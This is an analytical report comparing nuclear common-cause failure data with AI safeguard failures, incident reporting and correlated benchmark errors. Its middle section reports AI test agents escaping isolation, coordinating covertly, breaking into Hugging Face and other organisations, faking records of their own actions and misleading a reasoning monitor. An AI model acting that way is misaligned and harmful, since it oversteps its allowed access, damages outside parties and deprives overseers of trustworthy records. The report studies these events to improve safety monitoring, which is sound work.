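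Liu and colleagues conclude that the data can help analysts decide which digital failures to include in a risk model, but do not support routine reliability estimates. Those estimates would require consistent device identifiers, demands or operating hours, the number of devices in service and better records of causes.

The US nuclear industry's records fall short on digital failures despite decades of mandatory reporting, a shared database and trained analysts. The database was designed around mechanical and electrical equipment, and hundreds of digital events could not make up for the fields it lacked. AI developers could end up in the same position if they collect incidents without recording which model version was running, which safeguards were active and how many requests they had handled. Much of this information is hard to reconstruct years later.

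### Why the share of joint failures is no easier to estimate

An alpha factor is a ratio of event counts, so analysts can in principle calculate one without knowing the exposure. Several groups have counted how many digital events involved a shared cause. Brookhaven National Laboratory reviewed 618 licensee reports from 2005 to May 2016 and found 97 relevant events. The Electric Power Research Institute fully evaluated 322 events from 1987 to 2006. COMPSIS, an international exchange that ran from 2005 to 2011, published 82.

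| Review | Digital events | What the reviewers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPSIS | 82 | Events coded as common-cause failures | 16 | 20% |
| Brookhaven | 97 | Potential or confirmed common-cause failures | 18 | 19% |
| Electric Power Research Institute, safety-related systems | 49 | Same defect in redundant channels | 27 | 55% |
| Electric Power Research Institute, safety-related systems | 49 | Actual common-cause failure of a whole system | 0 | 0% |
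| Electric Power Research Institute, other systems | 273 | Same defect in redundant parts | 77 | 28% |

Of the same 49 events, 55 percent involved a shared defect but none involved a shared failure, so the estimate depends on which one counts. A shared defect does no harm until something triggers it. In one case, a flawed self-test could under certain conditions have blocked the signals that start emergency cooling, though operators could have started it by hand. Zero failures in 49 events is also weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of three the true share could still be as high as about 6 percent.

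Brookhaven's 18 events include both actual and potential joint failures. At the Oconee plant in 2011, valves that seal off the reactor containment failed to close because of an incorrect torque value. At Palo Verde in 2005, a hardware failure in the core protection calculator could have affected several redundant channels. Dividing 18 by 97 counts both events as full joint failures, whereas an impact vector would give the Palo Verde event less weight.

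The failure totals are also doubtful. The Nuclear Energy Agency points out that a redundant computer system may keep working when one processor fails, so plants may not report the failure. COMPSIS recorded 47 single failures. If plants left another 47 unreported, counting them would lower the share of common-cause failures from 20 to 12 percent.

COMPSIS had other difficulties that a new exchange between AI developers might share. Some countries with many digital plants, including France and Canada, did not take part in its second phase, and some members lacked the staff to submit events promptly. In 2012, members thought a database fit for quantitative analysis might take another decade. Fourteen years later, the US study found that its own much larger collection was still not good enough for that kind of analysis.

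### Ten events in 59 group-years

The international exchange on common-cause failures, ICDE, does record group-years. By 2026 it had recorded ten digital events, five of them complete failures, and 59 group-years. That would be one event every six group-years, about 16 times the average rate for the whole database, and complete failures would occur at about 100 times their average rate. These comparisons are valid only if the events and the group-years come from the same, fully observed set of equipment.

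According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's project page, *Computer-based Systems Important to Safety (COMPSIS) Project*, ICDE offered in 2012 to take in computer failures to preserve the COMPSIS data and analyse them qualitatively. COMPSIS had collected event reports, and its final report gives no group-years. Chatri and colleagues do not explain how ICDE's members chose the digital groups they have entered since.

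The exposure also looks far too small. Canada, France and Japan, all now members of ICDE, already had many reactors with digital controls in 2012. One digital group at each of just ten such reactors would have accumulated about 140 group-years by 2026. Another recent category, for failures that affect different types of component, has nine events and no group-years, so the database evidently includes some events without matching exposure.

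If members entered only groups in which something had gone wrong, ten groups observed for about six years each would produce these figures whatever the true failure rate was. Nobody has shown that members did this, but until it is known how they selected the groups, 10 divided by 59 cannot be treated as a failure rate. The members themselves plan to use the digital events for qualitative lessons.

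The proportion of complete failures is also inconclusive. All five digital events with at least two outright failures disabled the whole group, compared with 173 of 440 such events in the full database. Identical software could explain this, but so could digital groups of only two members, because two failures in a group of two are always a complete failure.

### When one fault disables several functions

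Analogue controls typically use a dedicated circuit for each task. Digital controls often run several tasks on the same processors and link those processors through a network, so one fault can disable equipment that does different jobs. In one COMPSIS event, excessive traffic on a plant's control network cut the power to the motors of the reactor recirculation pumps, and an operator had to shut down the reactor. At two other reactors, overloaded processors made the operators' screens go blank.

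Ma and colleagues call this an external digital common-cause failure. In an internal one, redundant parts of the digital system itself, such as two copies of a program, fail together. Analysts can try to describe internal failures with a beta or alpha factor, but they handle external ones differently.

An alpha factor covers shared causes that the risk model does not represent individually. With an external failure, analysts can tell from the design which functions depend on the faulty controller. They therefore model the controller as a separate component and connect it to everything it controls, as they do with a shared power supply.

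For example, suppose two cooling functions each have equipment that fails on 1 in 100 demands, and both depend on the same controller, which fails on 1 in 1,000. The controller disables both functions on 10 in 10,000 demands, and independent equipment failures add about 1 in 10,000, for a total of 11. If each function had its own controller and all failures were independent, both functions would fail on only about 1.2 in 10,000 demands. An analyst can calculate these rates from the design and the failure rates of single components, without having seen a joint failure. An alpha factor pooled from many plants would average over different designs, so it could not show the benefit of separating the controllers.

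This approach still requires a failure rate for the controller, which the digital records do not provide. Liu and colleagues suggest that analysts could also use a substitute event or test how much the result changes under pessimistic assumptions. The approach also works only for known connections. At one plant, staff discovered years after installation that relays controlling the emergency diesel generators contained software and could therefore share a fault.

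AI developers can make the same distinction. If one service passes every request to an input filter, an output filter and a monitor, its failure may bypass all three. The developer can model that service separately and estimate its failure rate from server logs. If a filter and the monitor run on the same language model, a diagram can show that both could misjudge the same request, but estimating how often this happens requires data on requests that both misjudged.

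### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Most nuclear records on digital systems concern equipment with little resemblance to AI. More than three quarters of the industry events involved hardware, and over half affected radiation monitors or plant process computers, which risk models generally leave out. Software faults in redundant safety channels, the closest match to AI safeguards, make up only a small part of the record.

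Nuclear safety software is deliberately simple and has written requirements, so an engineer can often point to the line of code that violates them. Language models have no comparably complete specification, so the cause of a failure is harder to establish. A beta factor of 1, which assumes that every failure is shared, is also a poor default for safeguards based on different models. The two AI judges in Yang's test shared only about half of their misses. Even copies of one model can respond differently to the same input if their answers involve random sampling.

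A fault in a protection system usually stays hidden until an unusual plant condition triggers it, whereas attackers search for inputs that defeat an AI model's safeguards. The US study does not examine cybersecurity in any depth, so its counts are weak evidence about failures that someone is trying to cause.

AI developers can record many more uses of their safeguards than nuclear operators can. Reactor safety systems rarely face a real demand, and the Electric Power Research Institute found too few demands for meaningful statistics. An AI safeguard may screen millions of requests a day, and the developer can log each one with the model version and the safeguards in use. Recognising the failures is harder. Of the digital failures in the licensee reports, plant staff noticed about two thirds during normal operation and found another quarter through testing. AI developers would have to check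 samples of accepted traffic to find the harmful requests that every safeguard missed.

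## What AI incident reports record and what they leave out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Several safeguards failed within a week, and OpenAI and outside investigators have since described the event at length. Few AI failures have such a detailed public record, so this one is a good case for examining what an analyst could learn about joint failures from existing reports.

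### Databases and reporting laws

Most of these reports describe incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm or breached a safety requirement. The AI Incident Database is a public collection whose editors group press and company reports about the same event under one number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. California and the European Union also require some reports.

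| Record | Who supplies the reports | What qualifies | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors, from press and company reports | Alleged harm involving an AI system | Anyone |
| OECD monitor | Software, from news articles | Actual or potential harm | Anyone |
| METR's catalogue | METR, from its own tests, public documents and companies | An agent clearly acts against its user's intention | Anyone |
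| California (SB 53) | Developers and members of the public | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | State officials, with yearly summaries for the public from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers | A serious incident | Regulators |

The AI Incident Database had reached at least entry 1,629 by the end of July 2026. Its entry on the Hugging Face break-in combines 12 reports and lists the alleged developers, the organisations harmed and the AI systems involved. The editors had to infer the date, 11 July, because Hugging Face said only that the intruder had been active over the weekend before the company disclosed the break-in. OpenAI later gave the same date for the break-in, but its agents had first got around their isolation in May.

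The OECD's software produced two entries for this one event, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and, a week later, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). The second entry wrongly lists the AI system as ChatGPT. The agents were running without ChatGPT's usual instructions and protections, so the error is serious for anyone studying safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

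Anthropic disclosed three comparable intrusions by its own models at the end of July. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers all three in one entry and describes the models' task as anomaly detection, although their task was to break into a machine. The AI Incident Database gives each intrusion its own number. Comparing the two companies by counting entries therefore produces opposite results in the two collections.

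Of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it releases with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes rather than how its models behave. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating, but it included only the most interesting. It warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

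California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The main qualifying events include harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model or loss of control over it if this causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

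California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold in its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A threshold this high excludes the single failures and near misses that an analyst needs for comparison.

A lower reporting threshold would not be enough, because a developer could complete the required form without mentioning any safeguards. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The state will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025), so the public does not yet have an official count of incidents.

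California has since sought information by other routes. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that the attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting. The framework's details matter beyond California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar ones (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*).

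The break-in was reportable in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. They warn, however, that future incidents may not be reportable. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models asks for more than California does, including a root-cause analysis that covers failed safeguards. The reports go to the regulator, so they do not help outside researchers.

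AI developers have no known counterpart to ICDE, the nuclear exchange whose members submit complete records in return for access to everyone else's. The closest is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But this was a single assessment, and only two of the cases in METR's catalogue are incidents the companies shared from their own records.

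### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI intended each agent in its test to work alone and without internet access. The agents' tasks were to exploit flaws in software, and many were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents could install software through an internal package service, which they discovered they could also use to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

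For these tests, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also had not applied the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, though it was already using them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

The July break-in was also not the first failure. OpenAI's account and its more detailed OpenAI technical report describe a series of episodes.

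| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team | Leaders of the July response did not know the message board existed |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took control of the package service | A monitoring tool, on 27 June | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 to 5 July | Overloaded the package service | Monitoring systems | Staff took the service offline, fixed flaws and resumed tests on 7 July |
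| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face contained the intrusion |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A monitoring tool | Staff stopped the test and began a wider investigation |

The earlier episodes are near misses of the kind that make up most of the nuclear database. On 27 June, for example, monitoring produced an alert, but the people who received it did not stop the test. The public learned of these episodes only because a later one caused serious harm to another company. A developer whose near misses never lead to a break-in has much less reason to publish them.

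OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six where its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the partner company that built the tests. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

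In September, Anthropic added a fourth intrusion, dating from January. The first search had missed the transcripts that contained it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four intrusions, but no others as serious. This is only moderately reassuring, because a search that misses half of all such intrusions could have produced the same result. If a search finds each intrusion with probability s, it finds all four with probability s⁴, which is still 5 percent when s is 0.47. The searchers also already knew about these four, which may have made them easier to find again.

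### Coding the disclosures like nuclear events

An ICDE analyst would first define the component group, in this case the safeguards that should stop an agent under test from harming outsiders. Neither company defines such a group, so the analyst would have to assemble one from the descriptions. The analyst could fill in most of the other fields at least partly.

| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
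| Safeguards that failed | Isolation from the internet, separation between agents, many agents' own restraint, response to early alerts | Isolation from the internet, the models' own restraint in most runs, checks on the test setup |
| Safeguards that held | Hugging Face's detection, OpenAI's alert on 19 July (after the break-in) | One model eventually stopped by itself |
| Safeguards not running | Hacking classifiers, reasoning monitors, product protections | Hacking classifiers, usual misuse monitoring |
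| Shared cause | One package service let agents communicate and reach the internet | One misunderstanding with one partner |
| Timing | Mostly known to the day | Known approximately |
| Single failures | Several earlier episodes, but no full count | No count |
| Exposure | No usable figure | 141,006 runs in the first review |

Safeguards that were not running are the hardest to code. Nuclear risk models separate a pump that fails from one that is out of service for maintenance, and incident coding needs the same distinction. If the group consists of the three safeguards that were active at OpenAI (isolation, the models' own restraint, and security monitoring with staff to respond), the impact vector is [0, 0, 1], because all three failed to prevent the break-in. If the analyst also counts the classifiers and the reasoning monitors, which were not running, as failures, the event becomes a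 failure of five safeguards out of five, even though nobody saw those two fail and they might have worked.

OpenAI later found in tests that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which suggests that monitoring would have helped. This is weaker evidence than an observed success, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour. An alert also does not guarantee that anybody stops the test, as the episode of 27 June shows.

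Agents contacted one another and reached the internet through the package service, so it defeated two kinds of isolation. How an analyst classifies this shared cause depends on where they draw the boundaries. If the service counts as part of the isolation, this is a joint failure within the group, but if it counts as separate equipment, the analyst would model it as a separate component, like a shared power supply.

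Failures also spread from agent to agent. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack and found that over 90 percent quickly joined in. Most of the 700 participating agents had read messages from the others, so their failures of restraint were not independent. The Decoder cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 automated actions. The incident can be correctly described as one event, 700 agents or 17,600 actions, but estimating an alpha factor requires the number of events.

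At Anthropic, one misunderstanding weakened two safeguards by leaving internet access open and making the instructions to the models false. Models told they were in a simulation had a reason to dismiss signs that their targets were real. Anthropic initially emphasised this explanation but later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly. An analyst reading the July account might code the false instructions as the main cause, while one reading the September account might code the models' training.

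All four intrusions happened in tests that came from the same partner and had the same kind of misconfiguration. They could count as four independent events or as four results of one cause. Treating them as independent would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

The record shows that one of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. A nuclear analyst would count the original event as a partial failure, as they would for a worn pump that happened to keep running. If the model continued in 70 percent of reruns, for instance, the event would count as 0.7 of a failure of restraint. Analysts have to use their judgement to estimate that probability for a pump, but an AI developer can measure it by rerunning the model.

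Exposure is the least satisfactory field. Three intrusions in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. Four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, a rate about 2,600 times lower, because the larger search also covered training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The most useful denominator would be the number of hacking tests in which the internet was open by mistake, which is probably smaller than either total. Public accounts of OpenAI's July tests mention tens of thousands of agents, but calculating a failure rate requires the number of tests OpenAI has run with the same safeguards.

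### How reporting could supply estimates

AI developers have a large advantage over nuclear operators because they can keep a transcript of everything a model does. They can run a new monitor on an old transcript and see whether it would have raised an alarm, whereas engineers cannot find out whether a different pump would have worked on the day one failed. Rerunning transcripts this way fills in some of the results for safeguards that were switched off and shows which safeguards miss the same cases.

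Anthropic assessed whether other safeguards would have caught its three main incidents. The hacking classifiers of a newer model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and classifiers from Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The model had justified the attack by reasoning that the environment was simulated, and this reasoning led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion. This is some of the clearest evidence in any public report of how two AI safeguards can fail together, but three incidents are too few to show how often it happens.

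Replays can't show how an agent would have behaved if a monitor had interrupted it, and developers may tune monitors on the same incidents they use to test them. Unlike nuclear plant equipment, agents can also falsify the records of what they did. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they had, in which OpenAI's agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions. All the cases they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

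Heavy use should also produce many events. If intrusions continued at the rate in Anthropic's first review, a million similar runs would contain about 21, along with many more cases in which one safeguard failed and another worked. The rate should now be lower because Anthropic has fixed the misconfiguration, but developers run so many tests that even rare failures can accumulate within months.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations have formal systems that collect extensive data on near misses as well as accidents, for use in both case reviews and aggregate analysis. The OpenAI episodes suggest that near misses would be informative for AI too. Between May and early July, staff or monitoring tools noticed the agents' activity three times, and each time the tests either continued or soon resumed. Before any outsider was harmed,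 a reader of those three records would have learned that the weak point was the response to alerts.

Companies might share records of near misses if the records were pooled confidentially. Two companies reported incidents to METR without being named publicly, possibly on condition of anonymity, and several gave it access to internal information. SB 53 already provides a confidential channel for large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. A similar channel for near misses would need common definitions and someone to check the entries, but not a new kind of institution.

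### Obstacles to using the reports

The lack of exposure data would be fairly easy to fix, because developers already log their models' activity. Selective reporting is harder to fix. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's public disclosure, and did not learn of the January intrusion until August. The organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed Claude entering their systems, so they could not have reported it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm may hold the records needed to establish what happened, and may not look at them without an outside trigger.

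Independent investigators can reduce this problem only if they are allowed to ask the relevant questions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But their agreement with the company excluded questions about how well its safeguards worked and whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. It also allowed OpenAI to redact non-public information from their report. They state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Even so, the most thorough outside account of the event does not provide the data needed to estimate dependence.

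Reports also go out of date quickly. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Failure data for the first model would overstate the risk from the other two. Safeguards change too, and faster after a serious incident. After the July break-in, OpenAI deactivated the research model, redesigned the isolation of its test environments and required reasoning monitors for tests of tool-using models at or above a certain level of ability.

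Old records are still useful. Nuclear analysts discard data from outdated equipment but still use old events to learn about causes. Similarly, a developer could keep using the finding that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor long after retiring both the model and the monitor. But the number of joint failures per million runs may be valid for only a few months, so developers would have to collect enough events to estimate it in that time.

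AI incident reports are also hard to anonymize because there are so few frontier developers. ICDE's reports can conceal which plant they describe because many plants are similar, but only four companies contributed models to METR's assessment. If a summary mentioned an intrusion through a package service in July, readers would know which company it meant. Regulators can protect companies by publishing less detail, but this removes information that an analyst needs.

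Aggregation removes the most information about joint failures. Suppose a state reports that, in 100 incidents, input filters failed 40 times and monitors failed 30 times. Both could have failed in anywhere from 0 to 30 of those incidents. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated within these incidents, the expected number would be 12. The totals are consistent with strong dependence, no dependence, or a tendency for one safeguard to work when the other fails. Similarly, in Anthropic's replays, the coding classifiers and the reasoning monitor each missed one incident, but these totals do not show whether it was the same one.

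California has not yet issued its first summary, so it could still report more than the number of incidents by type or severity. If it reports only those counts, even full compliance with SB 53 will not help anyone estimate how AI failures depend on one another.

### The smallest usable report

OpenAI's technical report recommends that companies protect each security objective with several independent controls. Companies would need records of how each control performed in the same events to check whether the controls are independent. METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and that investigators establish which safeguards were active. Incident reports with this information would need only a few more fields before they could support an estimate of how failures depend on one another.

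| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| **For each event or near miss** | |
| A common event number | Prevents double counting |
| Times of the first failure, later failures and discovery | Helps to separate shared causes from failures that spread |
| Versions of the model and safeguards | Shows which events are comparable |
| Status of each safeguard: worked, failed, switched off or not tested | Shows how many failed together |
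| Cause of each failure, from a fixed list | Separates shared causes from coincidences |
| How the failure came to light | Indicates which failures the log may miss |
| **For each period, including periods without events** | |
| Number of runs or requests under each combination of versions | Supplies the exposure |
| Size and results of a random audit | Gives an estimate of unnoticed failures |

The status "not tested" matters because many safeguards are tested only when another has failed. If isolation holds, an agent never contacts an outside system, so a monitor for suspicious outside contacts has nothing to detect. Recording that monitor as having worked in thousands of such runs would make it look more reliable than it is and make joint failures look rarer.

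The random audit is meant to find failures that no safeguard flags. The developer would pick transcripts at random and have people or separate tools examine them closely. Anthropic's search was much larger than such an audit needs to be, but its first stage picked out only transcripts with signs of internet access, about 9.2 million of the 481 million, so it could not have found harmful behaviour that left no such signs. A random sample can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to search for, though it needs to be large if they are rare.

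An analyst can fill in most of the event fields for the Hugging Face break-in from public documents, with some judgement about causes and boundaries, but cannot fill in either of the period fields. California's current form would supply a date and whatever the developer chose to include in the description.

Developers would not have to write a full report for every small failure. When one safeguard fails and the next one catches the problem, an automatic count by version and cause would be enough. Staff could write detailed reports only for events in which two or more safeguards failed. ICDE handles single failures this way in its population records.

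Regulators could also publish useful summaries without naming companies. If each of three safeguards either worked or failed, there are eight possible combinations, and a state could publish the number of events for each, pooled across developers, along with the total exposure. It would need to count separately the events in which a safeguard was switched off or not tested. Some combinations would be so rare that readers could guess the company, so the state might have to withhold those figures until it had several years of data. For the 100 incidents in the earlier example, these counts would give the actual number of joint failures instead of a range from 0 to 30.

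## Errors that AI models share on questions and programs

Incident reports rarely include exposure (the number of chances to fail) or single failures, but benchmarks supply both. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with known answers. Every model answers every question, so analysts can count how often each model fails alone and how often several fail together. Public leaderboards, which rank models by their benchmark scores, often release each model's answer to each question. They are the largest source of joint-failure data on AI, but exam questions differ from dangerous requests in ways that limit how well the data apply to safeguards.

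### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, used two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option among the questions that both answered wrongly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both erred | Expected from random guessing |
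|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The guessing rates differ because HELM questions have four options, three of them wrong, while most of the Hugging Face questions have ten. These rates are easy to exceed, however, because exam writers include tempting wrong options, and two students who have never met will often choose the same one.

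More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. On HELM, the study's regression predicts 60 percent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

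Errors in the answer key could partly explain why more accurate models appear to share more of their mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Two models that give the true answers to those questions will be marked wrong on all 20, with identical answers. Those 20 questions make up 20 percent of the errors for a model with 100 recorded errors, but only 4 percent for a model with 500. The overlap would therefore look larger among accurate models even if their real mistakes were unrelated.

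Shared errors matter most when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from other models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71 percent correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67 percent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, all nine judges still tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

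### Seven numbers from one pair of models

Researchers summarise shared errors in different ways, and the results are easy to confuse. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 100 wrong. Both are wrong on 40 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 24 of those. On 160 questions, therefore, at least one model is wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
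|---|---|---|
| Probability that one model errs when the other does | 40/100 | 0.40 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 24/40 | 0.60 |
| Both err, as a share of questions with any error | 40/160 | 0.25 |
| Same wrong answer, as a share of questions with any error | 24/160 | 0.15 |
| Joint errors relative to independence | 40/10 | 4 |
| Correlation between the models' errors | (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09 | 0.33 |
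| Agreement beyond chance | (0.864 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) | 0.27 |

The 0.60 corresponds to the figures from Kim and colleagues. It is the share of the two models' joint errors on which they gave the same answer, so it does not show how often both err. It would be the same if they shared 5 errors and gave the same answer on 3, or shared 100 and gave the same answer on 60. Whether wrong answers match matters when somebody compares them, because a disagreement is a warning that at least one model is wrong. A safeguard that only allows or blocks requests can miss a dangerous one only by allowing it, so for two such safeguards this measure would always be 1.

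The 0.25 resembles an alpha factor for two failures, but nobody has classified the errors by cause. About 10 of the 40 joint errors would be expected by chance, and an alpha factor would exclude those.

The last row is a simple version of Goel and colleagues' measure. Both models are right on 840 questions and make the same error on 24, so they agree on 864. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on about 813. The measure divides the excess agreement by the largest excess possible. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

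Models' errors can also be highly correlated without any shared flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* calculates a forecasting error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the predicted probability. If two models predict 50 percent every time, both have an error of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it does not. Their errors are perfectly correlated because they are measured against the same outcomes. The average correlation of 0.77 between models from three developers therefore partly reflects how unpredictable the events were.

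### Whether models from one family are more alike

A developer can easily use another company's model as a checker, but studies disagree about how independent the two models' errors are. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation between errors was 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. Together, the 17 models provided about as much information as three independent ones.

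*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested the hypothesis that an auditor from another model family would share fewer errors with the model whose judgements it checked, but found no such effect. A judge from Google's Gemma family and the larger of two judges from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than the two Qwen judges did. The auditor helped most when its errors differed most from those of the judge it replaced, regardless of model family. This comparison included only six arrangements and two judges.

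These results conflict less than they seem to. In *Hidden Clones*, the correlation is 0.14 lower between models from different families, but it is still 0.53, and a study of a few models could easily miss a difference of that size. Kim and colleagues also found that models of similar size share more errors, so a small and a large model from one family may share fewer errors than two large models from different families.

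How a model writes may be a better guide to which errors it shares with other models than who made it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the answers that 38 models gave to 100 open-ended prompts, using a compression program, which can store two texts in less space if they have patterns in common. They then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, using the other 36 models to estimate how likely models were to give each question's wrong answers.

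Excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as high in the least similar pairs as in the most similar (0.086 and 0.167). Similarity in meaning made practically no difference (0.141 and 0.139). The relationship is too weak to predict how a particular pair will fail, and even the least similar pairs agreed more than expected. A developer could use the method to shortlist checkers but would still have to test them.

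Changing how a model expresses its answer can also make shared errors slightly less common. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming requirements into formal specifications. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning in 25.2 percent of cases if they were written in the same formal language and 21.9 percent if they were written in different ones. On a second benchmark, the rates were 10.1 and 5.7 percent.

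### How difficulty makes failures coincide

As Ghanem and Al-Bander noted, even checkers with nothing in common miss the same hard inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for programs that separate teams write to the same requirements. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input x. This probability is the difficulty of the input. If two teams work independently, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

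P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure probability. The middle step follows from the definition of variance. A variance cannot be negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as multiplying their failure rates predicts. The two figures are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Difficulty alone could explain the 40 joint errors in the earlier example. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 questions are hard, each model independently gets 40 percent of those wrong, and neither errs on the easy questions. Each model then gets 100 questions wrong, and both get the same 40 wrong (250 × 0.4 × 0.4). In the formula, p² is 0.01 and the variance is 0.03.

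Variation in difficulty also reduces the benefit of voting. If a third model of the same kind is added and the three vote, the group fails when at least two of them err. If errors were independent and all questions equally difficult, the group would fail on 28 of the 1,000 questions. With the 250 hard questions, it fails on 88, only slightly fewer than the 100 a single model gets wrong. If each model got more than half of the hard questions wrong, the group would fail more often than a single model.

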